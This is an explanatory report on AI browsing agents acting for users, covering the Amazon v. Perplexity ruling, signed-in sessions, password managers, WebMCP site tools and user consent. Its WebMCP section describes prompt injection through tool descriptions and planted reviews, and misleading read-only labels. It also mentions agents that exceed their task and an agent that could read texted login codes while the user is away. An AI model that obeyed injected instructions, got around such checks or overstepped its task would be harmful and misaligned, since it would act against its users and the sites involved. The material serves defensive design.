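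Perplexity replied that to "access" a computer is to gain entry to it, and that none of its own computers connects to Amazon's. Amazon sends its pages to the user's computer, and the Assistant then sends screenshots to Perplexity. Perplexity also argued that the Assistant is only a tool with no intentions apart from the user's, so its actions are the user's, much as when Apple's Safari browser fills in a customer's address and card details.

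Both companies also have commercial interests in the outcome. Perplexity told the court that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertising (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then uses to enter. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he said, according to a Stockopedia news report.

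#### The appeals court's reasons

The Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction on 4 August 2026. Its opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), first establishes that Perplexity's servers do not communicate directly with Amazon's. It takes its description of the technology from a brief by the digital-rights group EFF and several other organisations.

The court then considered whether the Assistant could itself be the one accessing Amazon's computers. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which the judges read as a person or an organisation. They treated the Assistant as a tool, however advanced. On the evidence before them, they concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity had not accessed them by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

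*Power Ventures* did not change this result, because the court there had assumed that the company accessed Facebook and mainly analysed whether it had authorization. The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts interpret an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. Amazon's interpretation could have exposed its own customers to prosecution for helping Perplexity access Amazon's site.

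Amazon's evidence of harm was weak as well. The company said the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery option, but the court considered the damage to customer goodwill too abstract. Only one of the security risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site was not Amazon. The court concluded that an injunction would reduce consumer choice and needlessly limit a new technology.

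The court concluded that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers at all, so it did not decide whether Perplexity had authorization or whether a customer's permission overrides a site's objection. The ruling concerns a preliminary injunction and is based on the facts then before the court. The judges left open whether Perplexity could control the Assistant so closely that Perplexity itself would be accessing Amazon's computers. They did not rule on tort claims, which seek compensation for other civil wrongs, and wrote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

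Where the browser runs may therefore matter a great deal. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) advises developers to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the sites their agents visit. Comet runs on the user's computer, but a cloud browser runs on its provider's computers, which connect directly to the site. A cloud browser could therefore carry more legal risk than Comet when doing the same task for the same customer, although the site's owner might object equally to both.

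### From hacking law to contract law

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law. It also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that was inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). The accusation could matter if the disputed statement is about how Comet works, because the ruling depends on the facts the court had at the time.

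Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, the day before. Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from the product. Users who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that an unauthorized agent violates conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Constantin reports that Amazon compares shopping agents to food-delivery apps, which it says should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part. Amazon also says Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says users' passwords and payment methods go into secure storage, which lets Muse use them without seeing them.

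Contract law puts more of the risk on the customer, who accepted the site's terms. If a hotel's terms prohibit agents, a guest who uses one could be in breach, even if doing so is not hacking. The August ruling does not require a hotel to let any agent in.

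## Acting in the user's browser and logged-in accounts

A hotel may let an agent use its site but show member rates, loyalty points and existing bookings only to guests who sign in. To reach these, an agent can work in a browser where the user has already signed in, use a remote browser that keeps the user's logins, have a password manager fill in the credentials, or hand control to the user to sign in. None of these methods requires the model to see a password. They differ in where the credentials are stored, how often the user has to step in and what the hotel can tell about its visitor.

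### The user's own browser

Claude in Chrome, OpenAI's browser extension and Google's auto browse can all work in the user's existing browser. If the guest is still logged in to the hotel's site, the agent can use the account without signing in. The model never receives the password, but it sees whatever the account page shows, such as the guest's address and past stays. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* presents existing logins as a way to reach internal dashboards, old systems and supplier portals that have no direct connection to Claude.

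Page contents leave the user's device, although the cookie stays there. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* warns that everything visible in a tab where Claude is working becomes part of the conversation. According to OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*, OpenAI stores the page text, screenshots and other content that the agent takes in during the task, but keeps no separate, complete record of what the agent does in Chrome.

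When a user installs OpenAI's Chrome extension, Chrome may ask for permission to read and change data on all websites and to read the browsing history from all the user's signed-in devices. OpenAI's own software limits this access by asking the user, by default, before the agent uses a new site.

While the user's login session lasts, the agent's requests reach the site through the user's usual browser and internet connection, although a bot check may detect unusual behaviour. Anthropic lists a permission that lets its extension identify itself to Anthropic's servers, but none for identifying itself to the websites it visits. When the session expires, the site shows its login page, and the agent needs the user or a password manager to continue.

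Google's Gemini Spark agent gained access to users' signed-in Chrome accounts in July, first in the US, according to Android Authority's *Gemini Spark now works with Chrome* (2026). For this to work, the user's computer has to stay awake with Chrome running. Google explains that if the user closes the laptop, Spark may continue in a remote browser, where it stops at any login page until the user takes over. A booking that began in a signed-in account could therefore stall at a login page.

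### A remote browser that stays signed in

ChatGPT's cloud browser could not sign in to websites when OpenAI introduced it in ChatGPT Work. In July 2026, OpenAI told users that the browser worked only on public pages, accepted no credentials and would stop if a site required a login. On 25 August, OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* announced sign-in for Plus and Pro subscribers on sites that allow it. OpenAI describes the process as follows:

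1. The agent reaches a supported login page and pauses.
2. A separate model checks the request, and the page that will receive the credentials, for signs of phishing.
3. ChatGPT shows the user a sign-in form with the site's address and a preview. The user can also inspect the live site.
4. The user enters the username, the password and any security code. The form sends them directly to the remote browser, so the model does not see the username or password, and ChatGPT does not store them.
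5. The site accepts the login, and the agent continues in the signed-in session.

OpenAI does not keep the user's password, but its remote computer keeps the session, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in*. The agent can use the session for future tasks at any time until it expires and the user has to sign in again. For someone worried about misuse, the session therefore matters more than the password.

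Users can sign the cloud browser out of one site or all sites by deleting the cookies in ChatGPT's settings. Deleting a cookie does not always end the session on the site's server, so a user who suspects that somebody has copied the cookie should also sign out of all devices on the site itself.

The hotel can tell more about an agent in a cloud browser than about one in the guest's own browser. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains that the cloud browser signs its requests with Web Bot Auth, so the hotel can identify ChatGPT from the signature and the guest from the login. The hotel may also ask for a second factor because the login comes from a computer the guest has never used before.

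OpenAI has since added sign-in to dots, its always-on agents. It introduced them on 29 September 2026, each with its own cloud computer (*ChatGPT release notes*). In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television the user bought weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, and starts a refund request once the user approves. The user's session with the shop may well have expired by then. Dots can now sign in with ChatGPT's Password Manager or 1Password (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*), so the user doesn't have to type the password again.

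### Password managers

A password manager stores a user's logins and fills them in on request. 1Password began supporting Claude in July, according to MacRumors' *1Password for Claude Lets AI Log In Without Seeing Your Passwords* (2026). The security guide from 1Password describes each step:

1. Claude asks for a login to a particular site and can give a reason.
2. The 1Password desktop app shows the request with a matching login. The user approves it, chooses another or refuses.
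3. The app sends the approved login, in encrypted form, to 1Password's browser extension, which holds it in memory.
4. Claude stops reading the page while the extension fills in and submits the form.
5. If the login fails, the extension clears the fields before Claude looks at the page again.

For each saved login, Claude receives the name, username and associated websites, but never the password. The extension fills in a login only on a page that matches one of those websites, so a fake hotel site at another address would not receive the password even if Claude mistook it for the real one.

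The extension destroys its copy of the login when the task ends or the browser closes, and after nine hours at the latest. This ends Claude's access to the password but does not sign the user out of the hotel's site. The site's cookie can stay in the browser, and the agent could use it for a later task without another request to 1Password. 1Password acknowledges that its guarantees do not cover what the agent does after signing in.

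Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude* describes the integration as a beta for Macs that handles logins and one-time codes but not payment cards. Passkeys do not work, and "Sign in with Google" buttons may not, according to 1Password. 1Password can fill in one-time codes that it calculates from a secret saved with the login, but not a code that the hotel texts to the guest's phone.

Google Password Manager also withholds passwords from the model, but its permissions can last longer. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) explains that the agent asks for confirmation before Chrome signs in to a site. Chrome also keeps a list of sites where Gemini may sign in automatically, and a site stays on it until the user removes it. 1Password requires a new approval for each new agent session. Google's method is more convenient when a session expires during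 a long task, while 1Password gives the user another chance to refuse.

In both cases, what the hotel can tell about the visitor depends on the browser used to log in, not on the password manager.

### Handing control to the user

The user has to step in when a login requires something the software cannot supply, such as a fingerprint or a code on a phone. In Chrome, the user clicks "Take over task", completes the step in the same tab and gives the task back. ChatGPT sends a link that opens the cloud browser on the user's phone or computer. The user does not have to tell the agent the password, but the browser stays logged in afterward and the agent continues in that session.

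The model should not see the screen while the user types. OpenAI's retired ChatGPT agent took no screenshots while the user had control, according to the company's document *ChatGPT agent*. OpenAI does not repeat this assurance in its current guide to the cloud browser, so it is better to enter a password in the sign-in form than during a takeover. Before handing back control in any product, the user should check that no code or password is still visible on the page.

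When a guest takes over a cloud browser, the hotel's site still receives requests from the same remote computer. If the site blocks that browser, it may also block the guest, who would then have to open the site in their own browser.

### What a session allows

A website normally checks which account a request belongs to, but it has no record of what the user asked the agent to do. If a signed-in guest can book rooms, cancel stays, spend points and change the email address, an agent using that session can do the same. To make the booking, the agent only needs to see the member rate and make one reservation, but the user also takes on risk from everything else the account allows.

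Some sites reduce this risk by requiring fresh proof of identity, beyond a logged-in session, before a sensitive change. For example, the user may have to enter the current password to set a new one. But if the user's email is open in the same browser, the agent could request a reset link, open the message and choose a new password. So an agent that can finish the booking can also change the password, unless the site requires proof that the agent cannot obtain.

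Chrome can use AI to replace a compromised password after one click on supported sites, according to Google's *Help right where you need it*. Android Authority tried an experimental version that lets Gemini replace weak and reused passwords, but the feature got stuck while signing in. An agent can also accidentally misuse an account, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did on Pinterest.

Most of the remaining limits come from the agent's maker. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* prohibits Claude from making purchases, creating accounts or permanently deleting files and messages. These rules depend on Anthropic's model and safety checks, because the hotel's server would accept the agent's clicks as if they were the guest's. Google limits which origins its agent can use for a task. This protects the guest's bank account while the agent is on the hotel's site, but does little for the hotel account,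 since the booking page and the password settings usually share an origin.

### Logged-out modes, separate profiles and separate accounts

In a logged-out mode, an agent works without the user's session or account credentials. OpenAI offered this mode for ChatGPT in Atlas, its now-retired browser, according to Fortune (2025). The agent could still search, compare prices and perhaps book as a guest, but it could not see member rates or change account settings. The first version of the cloud browser had much the same limits.

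A separate browser profile has its own cookies, history and extensions. Anthropic recommends using Claude in a profile without access to sensitive accounts such as banking, healthcare and government services. If the user signs in only to a hotel's website in that profile, the agent has full control of the hotel account but cannot open the user's email to reset a password. The browser inside the ChatGPT desktop app is similarly separate because, OpenAI notes, it does not use the user's Chrome profile. However, if the user has also connected an email app to the agent, the agent can read messages without the browser.

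Giving the agent a separate account limits the damage it can do on the site itself. In business software, an administrator may be able to create an account that can enter invoices but cannot add users or change payment details. Consumer sites seldom offer such restricted accounts. A second loyalty account at the hotel would have the same settings as the first, but it would contain no points or past bookings. Losing it would therefore matter little to the user, although the points from the new stay would go to that account instead of the original one.

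### Booking with a loyalty account

In the hotel example, tax raised the total to €627, over the user's limit. Suppose loyalty members get 10% off the room rate. Three nights then cost €513, or €564.30 with tax, which is within the limit. The agent can therefore book the room only if it is signed in to a member's account. Signing in requires a password and a code that the hotel sends by text message.

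| Option | Price available | When the guest needs the texted code | Accounts the agent can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged-out mode | €627, over the limit | Never | None |
| The user's usual profile | €564.30 | Perhaps never, if the session is still live | The hotel's and any other that is signed in |
| A separate profile | €564.30 | At the first login | The hotel's only |
| A separate loyalty account | €564.30, if new members get the discount | At the first login | A hotel account without points or past stays, plus any others in the same profile |
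| ChatGPT's cloud browser | €564.30, if the hotel admits it | At the first login | The hotel's and any others signed in there |

A separate profile is the best choice here because it gets the member rate without exposing the guest's email or bank account. Adding a separate loyalty account would also protect the guest's existing points, but a guest using Claude would have to create it themselves because Claude isn't allowed to open accounts.

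The products also differ in how far they can take the booking. With Claude in Chrome, 1Password can fill in the password and the guest can type the code. Claude can then find the room, but Anthropic does not let it handle card details or make the purchase, so the guest has to do both. Google's auto browse can use Google Password Manager for the password, and the guest takes over to enter the code. It also leaves clicking the buy button to the guest, according to 9to5Google.

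In ChatGPT's cloud browser, the agent can continue to the booking after the guest enters the password and code in the sign-in form. It asks for approval before confirming the booking, and the guest may still have to take over to enter the card details. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a way for agents to pay without seeing those details, but so far the feature is available only to some US subscribers.

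The guest may also need to be present when the code is texted, because such codes often expire within minutes. A guest who starts the task and goes to bed may find in the morning that the agent never got past the login. The guest can avoid this by signing in at the start, provided the session lasts until the booking is complete.

On some Macs, an agent might be able to read the login code itself. OpenAI's Apple Messages plugin lets the ChatGPT desktop app read and search text messages, although OpenAI does not present it as a way to retrieve login codes. If the guest's phone forwards its messages to the Mac, the agent could find the code there and continue without pausing. But the hotel sends the code to check that the person signing in has the guest's phone. An agent with access to both the password manager and the messages could enter the password and the code while the guest is away.

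## Tools and interfaces that websites offer to agents

An agent that has signed in to a hotel's website still has to use pages designed for people. It has to find the date fields, choose dates in the calendar and read the total off the screen. The site's developers can remove much of this work by offering a tool, which is a named function that accepts specified inputs and returns a result. The agent then calls the function instead of clicking through the form.

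### The hotel form as a tool

Suppose the hotel offers a tool named `search_rooms` with four inputs.

| Input | Type | Value for the example booking |
|---|---|---|
| `check_in` | Date | 2027-03-12 |
| `nights` | Whole number | 3 |
| `adults` | Whole number | 2 |
| `refundable_only` | True or false | true |

For each available rate, the tool returns the room type, an identifier, the price before tax, the tax, the total and the deadline for free cancellation. In the running example, the tool would return the full €627, so the agent could reject the rate at the first step instead of the last.

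Typed inputs also prevent some of the errors that agents make on web pages. The agent sends the date in a fixed format instead of clicking through a calendar. It specifies the setting it wants, so sending `refundable_only: true` twice has the same effect as sending it once, whereas clicking a toggle a second time reverses it. Every rate has its own identifier, so the agent does not have to work out which of three identical "Select" buttons belongs to which room.

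The agent still has to know whether its user would accept a credit as a refund, and it still depends on the hotel's data. If the hotel leaves tax out of the result, the tool is no better than the merchant pages where de Valois-Franklin and colleagues could not determine the full price. InfoQ's *WebMCP Standard Proposal for Agentic Web Actuation Now Available in Chrome* notes that an agent "can execute the wrong action cleanly" if, for example, a refund tool applies an outdated policy.

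### Registering a tool with WebMCP

With the proposed standard WebMCP, a developer can register such a tool in JavaScript, the programming language that web pages run. The hotel's tool might look like this:

```js
document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: "search_rooms",
  description: "Finds available rooms. Returns totals with tax " +
               "and cancellation deadlines. Does not book.",
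  inputSchema: {
    type: "object",
    properties: {
      check_in: { type: "string", format: "date" },
      nights: { type: "integer", minimum: 1 },
      adults: { type: "integer", minimum: 1 },
      refundable_only: { type: "boolean" }
    },
    required: ["check_in", "nights", "adults"]
  },
  annotations: { readOnlyHint: true },
  execute: async (input) => findRooms(input)
});
```

The model uses the name and description to choose a tool. `inputSchema` lists the inputs in JSON Schema, a common format for describing data. `execute` runs when the agent calls the tool, and here it passes the inputs to `findRooms`, the function that the hotel's Search button already uses. `readOnlyHint` indicates that the tool changes nothing. The layout follows Google Chrome Labs' *WebMCP* demo, in which an agent reserves a consultation by sending a date, time, name and email address to a tool called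 `bookSlot`.

The other method needs no JavaScript. The developer adds a few attributes to an ordinary HTML form:

```html
<form toolname="search_rooms"
      tooldescription="Finds rooms and shows totals with tax"
      toolautosubmit>
  <input type="date" name="check_in" required>
  <input type="number" name="nights" min="1" required>
  <input type="number" name="adults" min="1" required>
  <button>Search</button>
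</form>
```

The browser turns the form's fields into the tool's inputs. The `toolautosubmit` attribute lets the agent submit the form as well as fill it in. A hotel could include it on the search form but leave it off the final booking form, so that the guest would press the button. Chrome supports both methods, but according to the unofficial guide *WebMCP*, the specification defines only the JavaScript one so far.

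### How an agent finds and calls a tool

A call takes five steps:

1. The agent opens the page, and the page's code registers its tools with the browser.
2. The agent's harness asks the browser for the list of tools, using `getTools()`, and passes the names, descriptions and inputs to the model.
3. The model picks a tool and writes the inputs.
4. The harness sends them to the browser with `executeTool()`, and the browser runs the tool's function inside the page.
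5. The function returns its result to the agent. It can also update the page, so the user sees the same rooms.

The list of tools can change as the agent moves through a site. *Web MCP tools*, a developer guide from the e-commerce company Shopify, advises agents to fetch the list again after each page change, because Shopify's checkout offers different tools from its shop pages. It also warns that a call returns nothing if the browser moves to another page before the result arrives. If this happened during a booking call, the agent would not know whether the reservation exists.

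The function runs in the page, so it uses the user's session. Microsoft's *Expose site actions to AI agents with WebMCP* (2026) explains that a tool has the same access as the page's other code and does not bypass the site's login or permission checks. If the guest has signed in to the loyalty account, `search_rooms` can return the member total of €564.30 without a separate login.

By default, only the page itself and embedded content from the same origin can register tools. If another company supplies the payment form on a hotel's page, that form cannot register tools unless the hotel adds a permission to the form's frame. ChatGPT is stricter and ignores tools that only embedded content provides, according to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*. It might therefore use a tool to find a room but still have to fill in the card form by clicking and typing, or leave it to the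 guest.

### WebMCP, MCP servers and ordinary APIs

The form of WebMCP's tools comes from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), but MCP tools usually run on a server, so an agent can connect to a hotel's MCP server without opening the hotel's website. An ordinary API also runs on a server, but a developer normally has to read its documentation and write code for it, whereas an MCP server supplies its list of tools in a form that a model can use straight away.

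| | WebMCP | MCP server | Ordinary API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hosts it | The hotel, in its web page | The hotel or another company, on a server | The hotel or its booking-software supplier, on a server |
| How the agent finds the functions | By opening the page | By connecting to the server | Through code that a developer wrote for that API |
| Whose login applies | The user's session in that browser | A separate authorisation, often through a system called OAuth | A key or a separate authorisation |
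| Works without a browser | No | Yes | Yes |

With WebMCP, the hotel can reuse its page's code and the guest's session, whereas with an MCP server it has to connect each request to the right guest account, or the agent will see only the public price of €627. But the server works even when the guest's laptop is off, which suits tasks such as checking every night whether the price has fallen. Salesforce chose the server approach in April 2026, when it opened all its platform's functions to agents through APIs, MCP tools and typed commands, so they don't need a browser (PPC Land).

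WebMCP needs a page open in a browser, but the browser does not have to run on the user's computer. Cloudflare's *Browser Run adds WebMCP support* (2026) shows an agent booking a hotel with WebMCP tools in one of Cloudflare's remote browsers. Google now acknowledges that tools may run in a browser without a visible window, although it designed WebMCP mainly for a local browser with a person present. An agent has to visit a site to learn whether it offers any tools, so it cannot discover them if a bot check blocks the agent first.

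### Descriptions that mislead

A website's owner writes both a tool's description, which the model reads, and its code, and the browser does not check that they agree. Even an honest developer can mislead an agent with a vague name. The World Wide Web Consortium's *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* gives the example of a shop's tool called `finalizeCart`, which could mean "show the finished cart" or "complete the purchase". If the agent bought the goods when the user only wanted to see the cart, the agent's maker and the shop could each blame the other.

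Chrome for Developers (2026), Google's documentation for web developers, warns agent makers about two forms of prompt injection. A dishonest site owner can hide instructions in a tool's name, inputs or description. A trustworthy site's tool can also return text that somebody else planted, such as a guest review addressed to the agent.

An agent can also reveal information that the task does not need when it fills in a tool's inputs. Suppose `search_rooms` had an optional input called `max_budget`. An agent trying to be helpful might enter 600, and the hotel would then know how much the guest was willing to pay before it quoted a price. The agent can compare the total with the limit itself, so it does not need to send the figure. Chrome for Developers suggests having a second model, which has not read the site's text, check that each call fits the user's request and shares personal details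 only when the tool strictly needs them.

Chrome for Developers (2026) describes three labels that site owners can give their tools. `readOnlyHint` is for tools that change nothing, `consequentialHint` is for actions such as booking travel or transferring money, and `untrustedContentHint` is for results that include other people's text. The agent or browser can use these labels to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. Chrome for Developers also recommends keeping each tool description under 500 characters and each result under 1,500. To follow these limits, a hotel with long cancellation terms would have to shorten them and could leave out an important exception.

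These labels help when a site is honest, but the site's owner writes both the labels and the description. Google advises agent makers to assume that a tool changes something unless its description or labels clearly indicate otherwise. A hotel could therefore mark a booking tool as read-only to avoid the confirmation that an accurate label should trigger. OpenAI relies less on what the site claims. Before every call, ChatGPT reviews the tool and the information the tool would receive. It also asks the user before a purchase and does not accept a website's instructions as authorisation. OpenAI still warns that tools may offer functions that do not appear on the page, which makes it harder for a user to notice what a tool can do.

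### Do tools work better than pages?

The most useful controlled comparison is *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (2025), by Steiner, Peeters and Bizer of the University of Mannheim. They built four simulated shops with 4,421 product offers and gave agents the same 91 tasks through different interfaces. The tasks ranged from finding every offer for a particular processor to completing a purchase. The agents used GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, all models from 2025.

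One agent used the shops' web pages, which it read through the accessibility tree. A second called each shop's own MCP tools. A third used NLWeb, an extension of MCP in which every site accepts questions in ordinary language and returns results in the same format. The fourth used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), searching for products only in an index that the researchers had built from the shops' pages. It had special functions for the cart and checkout.

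The researchers counted a search task as complete only if the agent returned exactly the right set of products. They also calculated F1, which gives credit for partly correct answers. It combines precision *P*, the share of returned products that are right, with recall *R*, the share of right products that the agent returned:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If four offers match and the agent returns three of them plus a wrong one, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.75, but the task counts as incomplete.

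| Interface | Tasks completed | F1 | Tokens per task | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 57% | 0.67 | 241,000 | $0.52 | 291 s |
| MCP | 62% | 0.75 | 140,000 | $0.27 | 62 s |
| NLWeb | 64% | 0.76 | 71,000 | $0.10 | 53 s |
| Search index (RAG) | 68% | 0.77 | 47,000 | $0.10 | 50 s |

MCP roughly halved the cost and cut the time by almost 80%, but raised the completion rate by only five percentage points. Part of that gain may come from better search rather than the interface. The page-based agent had to use each shop's ordinary text search, while the other three agents used a system that matches products by meaning. Shops could add that system to their pages too.

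The results for adding products to a cart and checking out are more relevant to a booking. There were 15 such tasks, so one task changes a model's completion rate by almost seven percentage points.

| Model | Completed with pages | Completed with MCP | Cost with pages | Cost with MCP | Time with pages | Time with MCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 73% | $0.27 | $0.09 | 79 s | 13 s |
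| GPT-5 | 67% | 93% | $0.35 | $0.28 | 395 s | 88 s |
| GPT-5 mini | 53% | 67% | $0.05 | $0.08 | 153 s | 160 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87% | 93% | $0.71 | $0.56 | 189 s | 40 s |

Together, these rates mean that agents completed 49 of 60 tasks with MCP and 46 with pages, a difference too small to prove much. The oldest model did best of all with pages and worse with tools, and GPT-5 mini cost more to run with MCP. MCP had a clearer advantage in F1 score on these tasks, 0.92 against 0.77, which suggests that its failed attempts were more often nearly right.

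Tools helped most when the request was precise. For specific products, agents scored 0.90 with MCP and 0.77 with web pages. For vague requests, such as keyboards for working away from a desk, they scored 0.59 with MCP and 0.63 with pages. Steiner and colleagues examined the errors of GPT-4.1 with MCP and counted 199 wrong products included and 45 right ones missed. The agent had reached the data but misjudged which products met the request. A hotel tool would likewise help an agent more with entering dates than with choosing between two rooms for a guest who wants "somewhere quiet".

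The study did not include WebMCP, and its shops had no bot checks. Newer models operate pages far better than the four it tested, so the gap in success has probably narrowed. The gap in cost may last longer, because even the best models in Artificial Analysis' office tests cost less when they worked on files directly than through a browser. There is less evidence for WebMCP itself. InfoQ quotes a developer who measured about 90% fewer tokens when testing web apps with WebMCP tools instead of screenshots, but these were initial results, and the developer had built the software being tested.

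### Checkout protocols

After an agent finds a product through a search tool, it still has to pay, and every shop has its own checkout. Two protocols give agents and merchants a common format for checkout, so developers do not have to write new code for each shop. OpenAI introduced the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) in September 2025 alongside Instant Checkout, a feature for buying things inside ChatGPT, built with the payments company Stripe. Google followed in January 2026 with the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), whose launch partners included Shopify, Etsy, Walmart, Target and Wayfair.

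On Shopify, UCP and WebMCP work together. An agent can fetch a store's UCP profile from a standard web address and learn which services the store offers and how it handles payment. It can use this information to continue the purchase over UCP, or it can stay on the page and use WebMCP tools that return the checkout in UCP's format. A purchase on the page proceeds as follows:

1. `update_cart` sets the cart to exactly the items that the agent lists. If the shopper has changed the cart since the agent last read it, the tool leaves it alone and returns the current version.
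2. `proceed_to_checkout` takes the browser tab to the checkout, which registers its own tools.
3. `update_checkout` fills in the contact details, delivery, discount codes and payment.
4. `get_checkout` reads the result, so that the agent can compare it with the user's request.
5. `complete_checkout` places the order after the buyer confirms it.

This design avoids some failures that agents have on ordinary pages. Repeating the first call does not add a second copy of an item to the cart, whereas clicking "Add" twice might. After the order, the agent can call `get_checkout` to read the receipt on the thank-you page and check what it bought.

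In March 2026, OpenAI scaled back Instant Checkout and returned purchases to merchants' own checkouts. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues cite the change as a sign that merchants' websites remain a place where agents' purchases are decided and completed. One likely reason for the change is that a checkout protocol works only where a merchant has adopted it, so a shopper who finds a product in the chat may still have to leave to buy it. The merchant's own checkout already handles that shop's taxes, delivery options and discounts. UCP also depends on adoption, but Shopify's version keeps the sale in the store's own checkout, so a merchant gives up less by supporting it.

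### Will websites adopt them?

Critics often object that few site owners will do extra work for agents that can already click. WebMCP's short history offers evidence for and against this. Google opened an early preview in February 2026, and developers could switch the feature on for themselves in Chrome 146. In May, Chromium's *Intent to Experiment* (2026), a request to the project that builds Chrome's underlying code, won approval for an origin trial in Chrome 149 to 156. In an origin trial, a site's owner registers and adds a token to the site, which turns on an unfinished feature for visitors without their having to change any settings.

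In May, Chromium planned to release WebMCP fully in Chrome 157. Chrome 156 reached ordinary users in October, according to web.dev's *New to the web platform in October* (2026), but the feature still looked unfinished in early December. Edge, which uses the same underlying code, has its own trial. Microsoft's *WebMCP* listed 17 November 2026 as the trial's last day, but Microsoft was still asking site owners to register in its documentation of 2 December, so it appears to have extended the trial. In the same documentation, Microsoft calls WebMCP experimental and warns that its design may change.

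The WebMCP interface has already changed several times. *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents* (Nabors, 2026) lists functions that the designers removed or replaced within weeks, and notes that the whole interface moved to a different part of the browser's code. A hotel that added tools in the spring might have had to rewrite them by the autumn. Chromium's developers acknowledge that some sites will have to duplicate functions that their pages already use, although they hope that most tools will be thin wrappers around existing code.

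Other browser makers have not followed. According to W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026), a record of discussions in the consortium's architecture group, the team behind WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari, opposes the proposal, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, is watching it. The WebKit team argues, in a response quoted in hidde.blog's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics*, that a page that is hard for agents to use has poor labels and structure. Fixing those would help both agents and people who use screen readers. The team also argues that an added tool would not be reliable, since the specification offers "no guarantee that a WebMCP tool's declared intent matches its actual behavior".

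Some members of the architecture group share this view. Dominic Farolino, who is developing WebMCP, wrote in August that it was the main source of resistance within the group, though the group had not reached a formal position. The argument is strong for the hotel's search form, where clear labels and standard date fields would remove most of the difficulty for everyone. It is weaker for the result, because a well-labelled page can still spread the price, tax and refund terms over four screens, whereas a tool can return them together.

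Individual shops may not have to do anything to offer WebMCP tools, which is the best evidence against the objection. Shopify announced in August 2026 that tools were live on every store using Liquid, its standard template system, with nothing to install (*WebMCP support for Liquid and Hydrogen storefronts*). The next day, Cloudflare previewed a feature that adds WebMCP from its own network, which sits between a site and its visitors, according to Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites*. The supplier of a small hotel's booking software could do the same, giving all its customers a tool like `search_rooms` at once.

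Agents have to support the tools too. OpenAI added them to ChatGPT's desktop browser on 25 August, initially for two models and not for company or university workspaces (Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Adds WebMCP Site Tools To ChatGPT's Browser*). They do not work when ChatGPT operates the user's Chrome. Google announced in May that Gemini in Chrome would support WebMCP soon. A few large companies have spread the tools quickly through online retail, but the number of stores that offer them does not show how often agents use them. A shop platform's decision to offer the tools also does little to bring them to other kinds of sites, such as those of hotels.

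### When a site has no tools

For now, an agent booking a room on an unfamiliar site will probably find no tools and have to work from the page. ChatGPT falls back to ordinary browsing in this case, and Steiner and colleagues also recommend trying tools or an index first and using pages as the fallback. Microsoft advises site owners to keep their normal controls because agents may still need them.

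Many sites will offer tools for only part of a task. On the hotel's site, the agent might get the dates and total from `search_rooms`, type the guest's name into an ordinary form and leave the guest to enter the card details. Shopify asks agents to hand the checkout to the buyer if there are no checkout tools, and not to work around a tool by operating the page's controls. An agent that switches to clicking after a tool rejects a request could bypass a limit that the site's owner set on purpose. If `search_rooms` returns no refundable room under €600, the agent should tell the guest rather than search the page for one.

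## How users grant permission and what it covers

An agent needs the user's consent to act for them, whether it books a hotel room through a tool or by clicking through a website. A user who types "Book me a room" has not yet seen the hotel, the price or the cancellation terms, so the request is not necessarily consent to everything the booking involves. Consent can cover a goal, a site, a type of action or a single act.

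| What the user agrees to | In the hotel example | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | A refundable room for three nights, up to €600 | Which hotel, which room, and what to accept on the way |
| A site | The agent may act on this hotel's website | What it does there |
| A type of action | The agent may make bookings | Which booking, and at what price |
| A particular act | Pay this hotel €570 for this room on these terms | Very little, unless the page changes |

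Letting an agent act on the hotel's site does not settle which room to book. Even a user who asks for a room under €600 has not agreed to give the hotel a phone number. Several participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, described agents that stayed inside the permitted workspace but did more than the task required. The user's permission also does not mean that the hotel has consented to the agent's visit.

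### Site grants, prompts and plans

On some websites, Claude in Chrome needs approval for every action. The user can allow one action, always allow actions on that site, or decline. Even after the user grants permanent permission, Anthropic has Claude ask before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorisation. Permanent permission covers the whole site until the user revokes it in the extension's settings. On a hotel booking site, that includes the page for cancelling existing stays.

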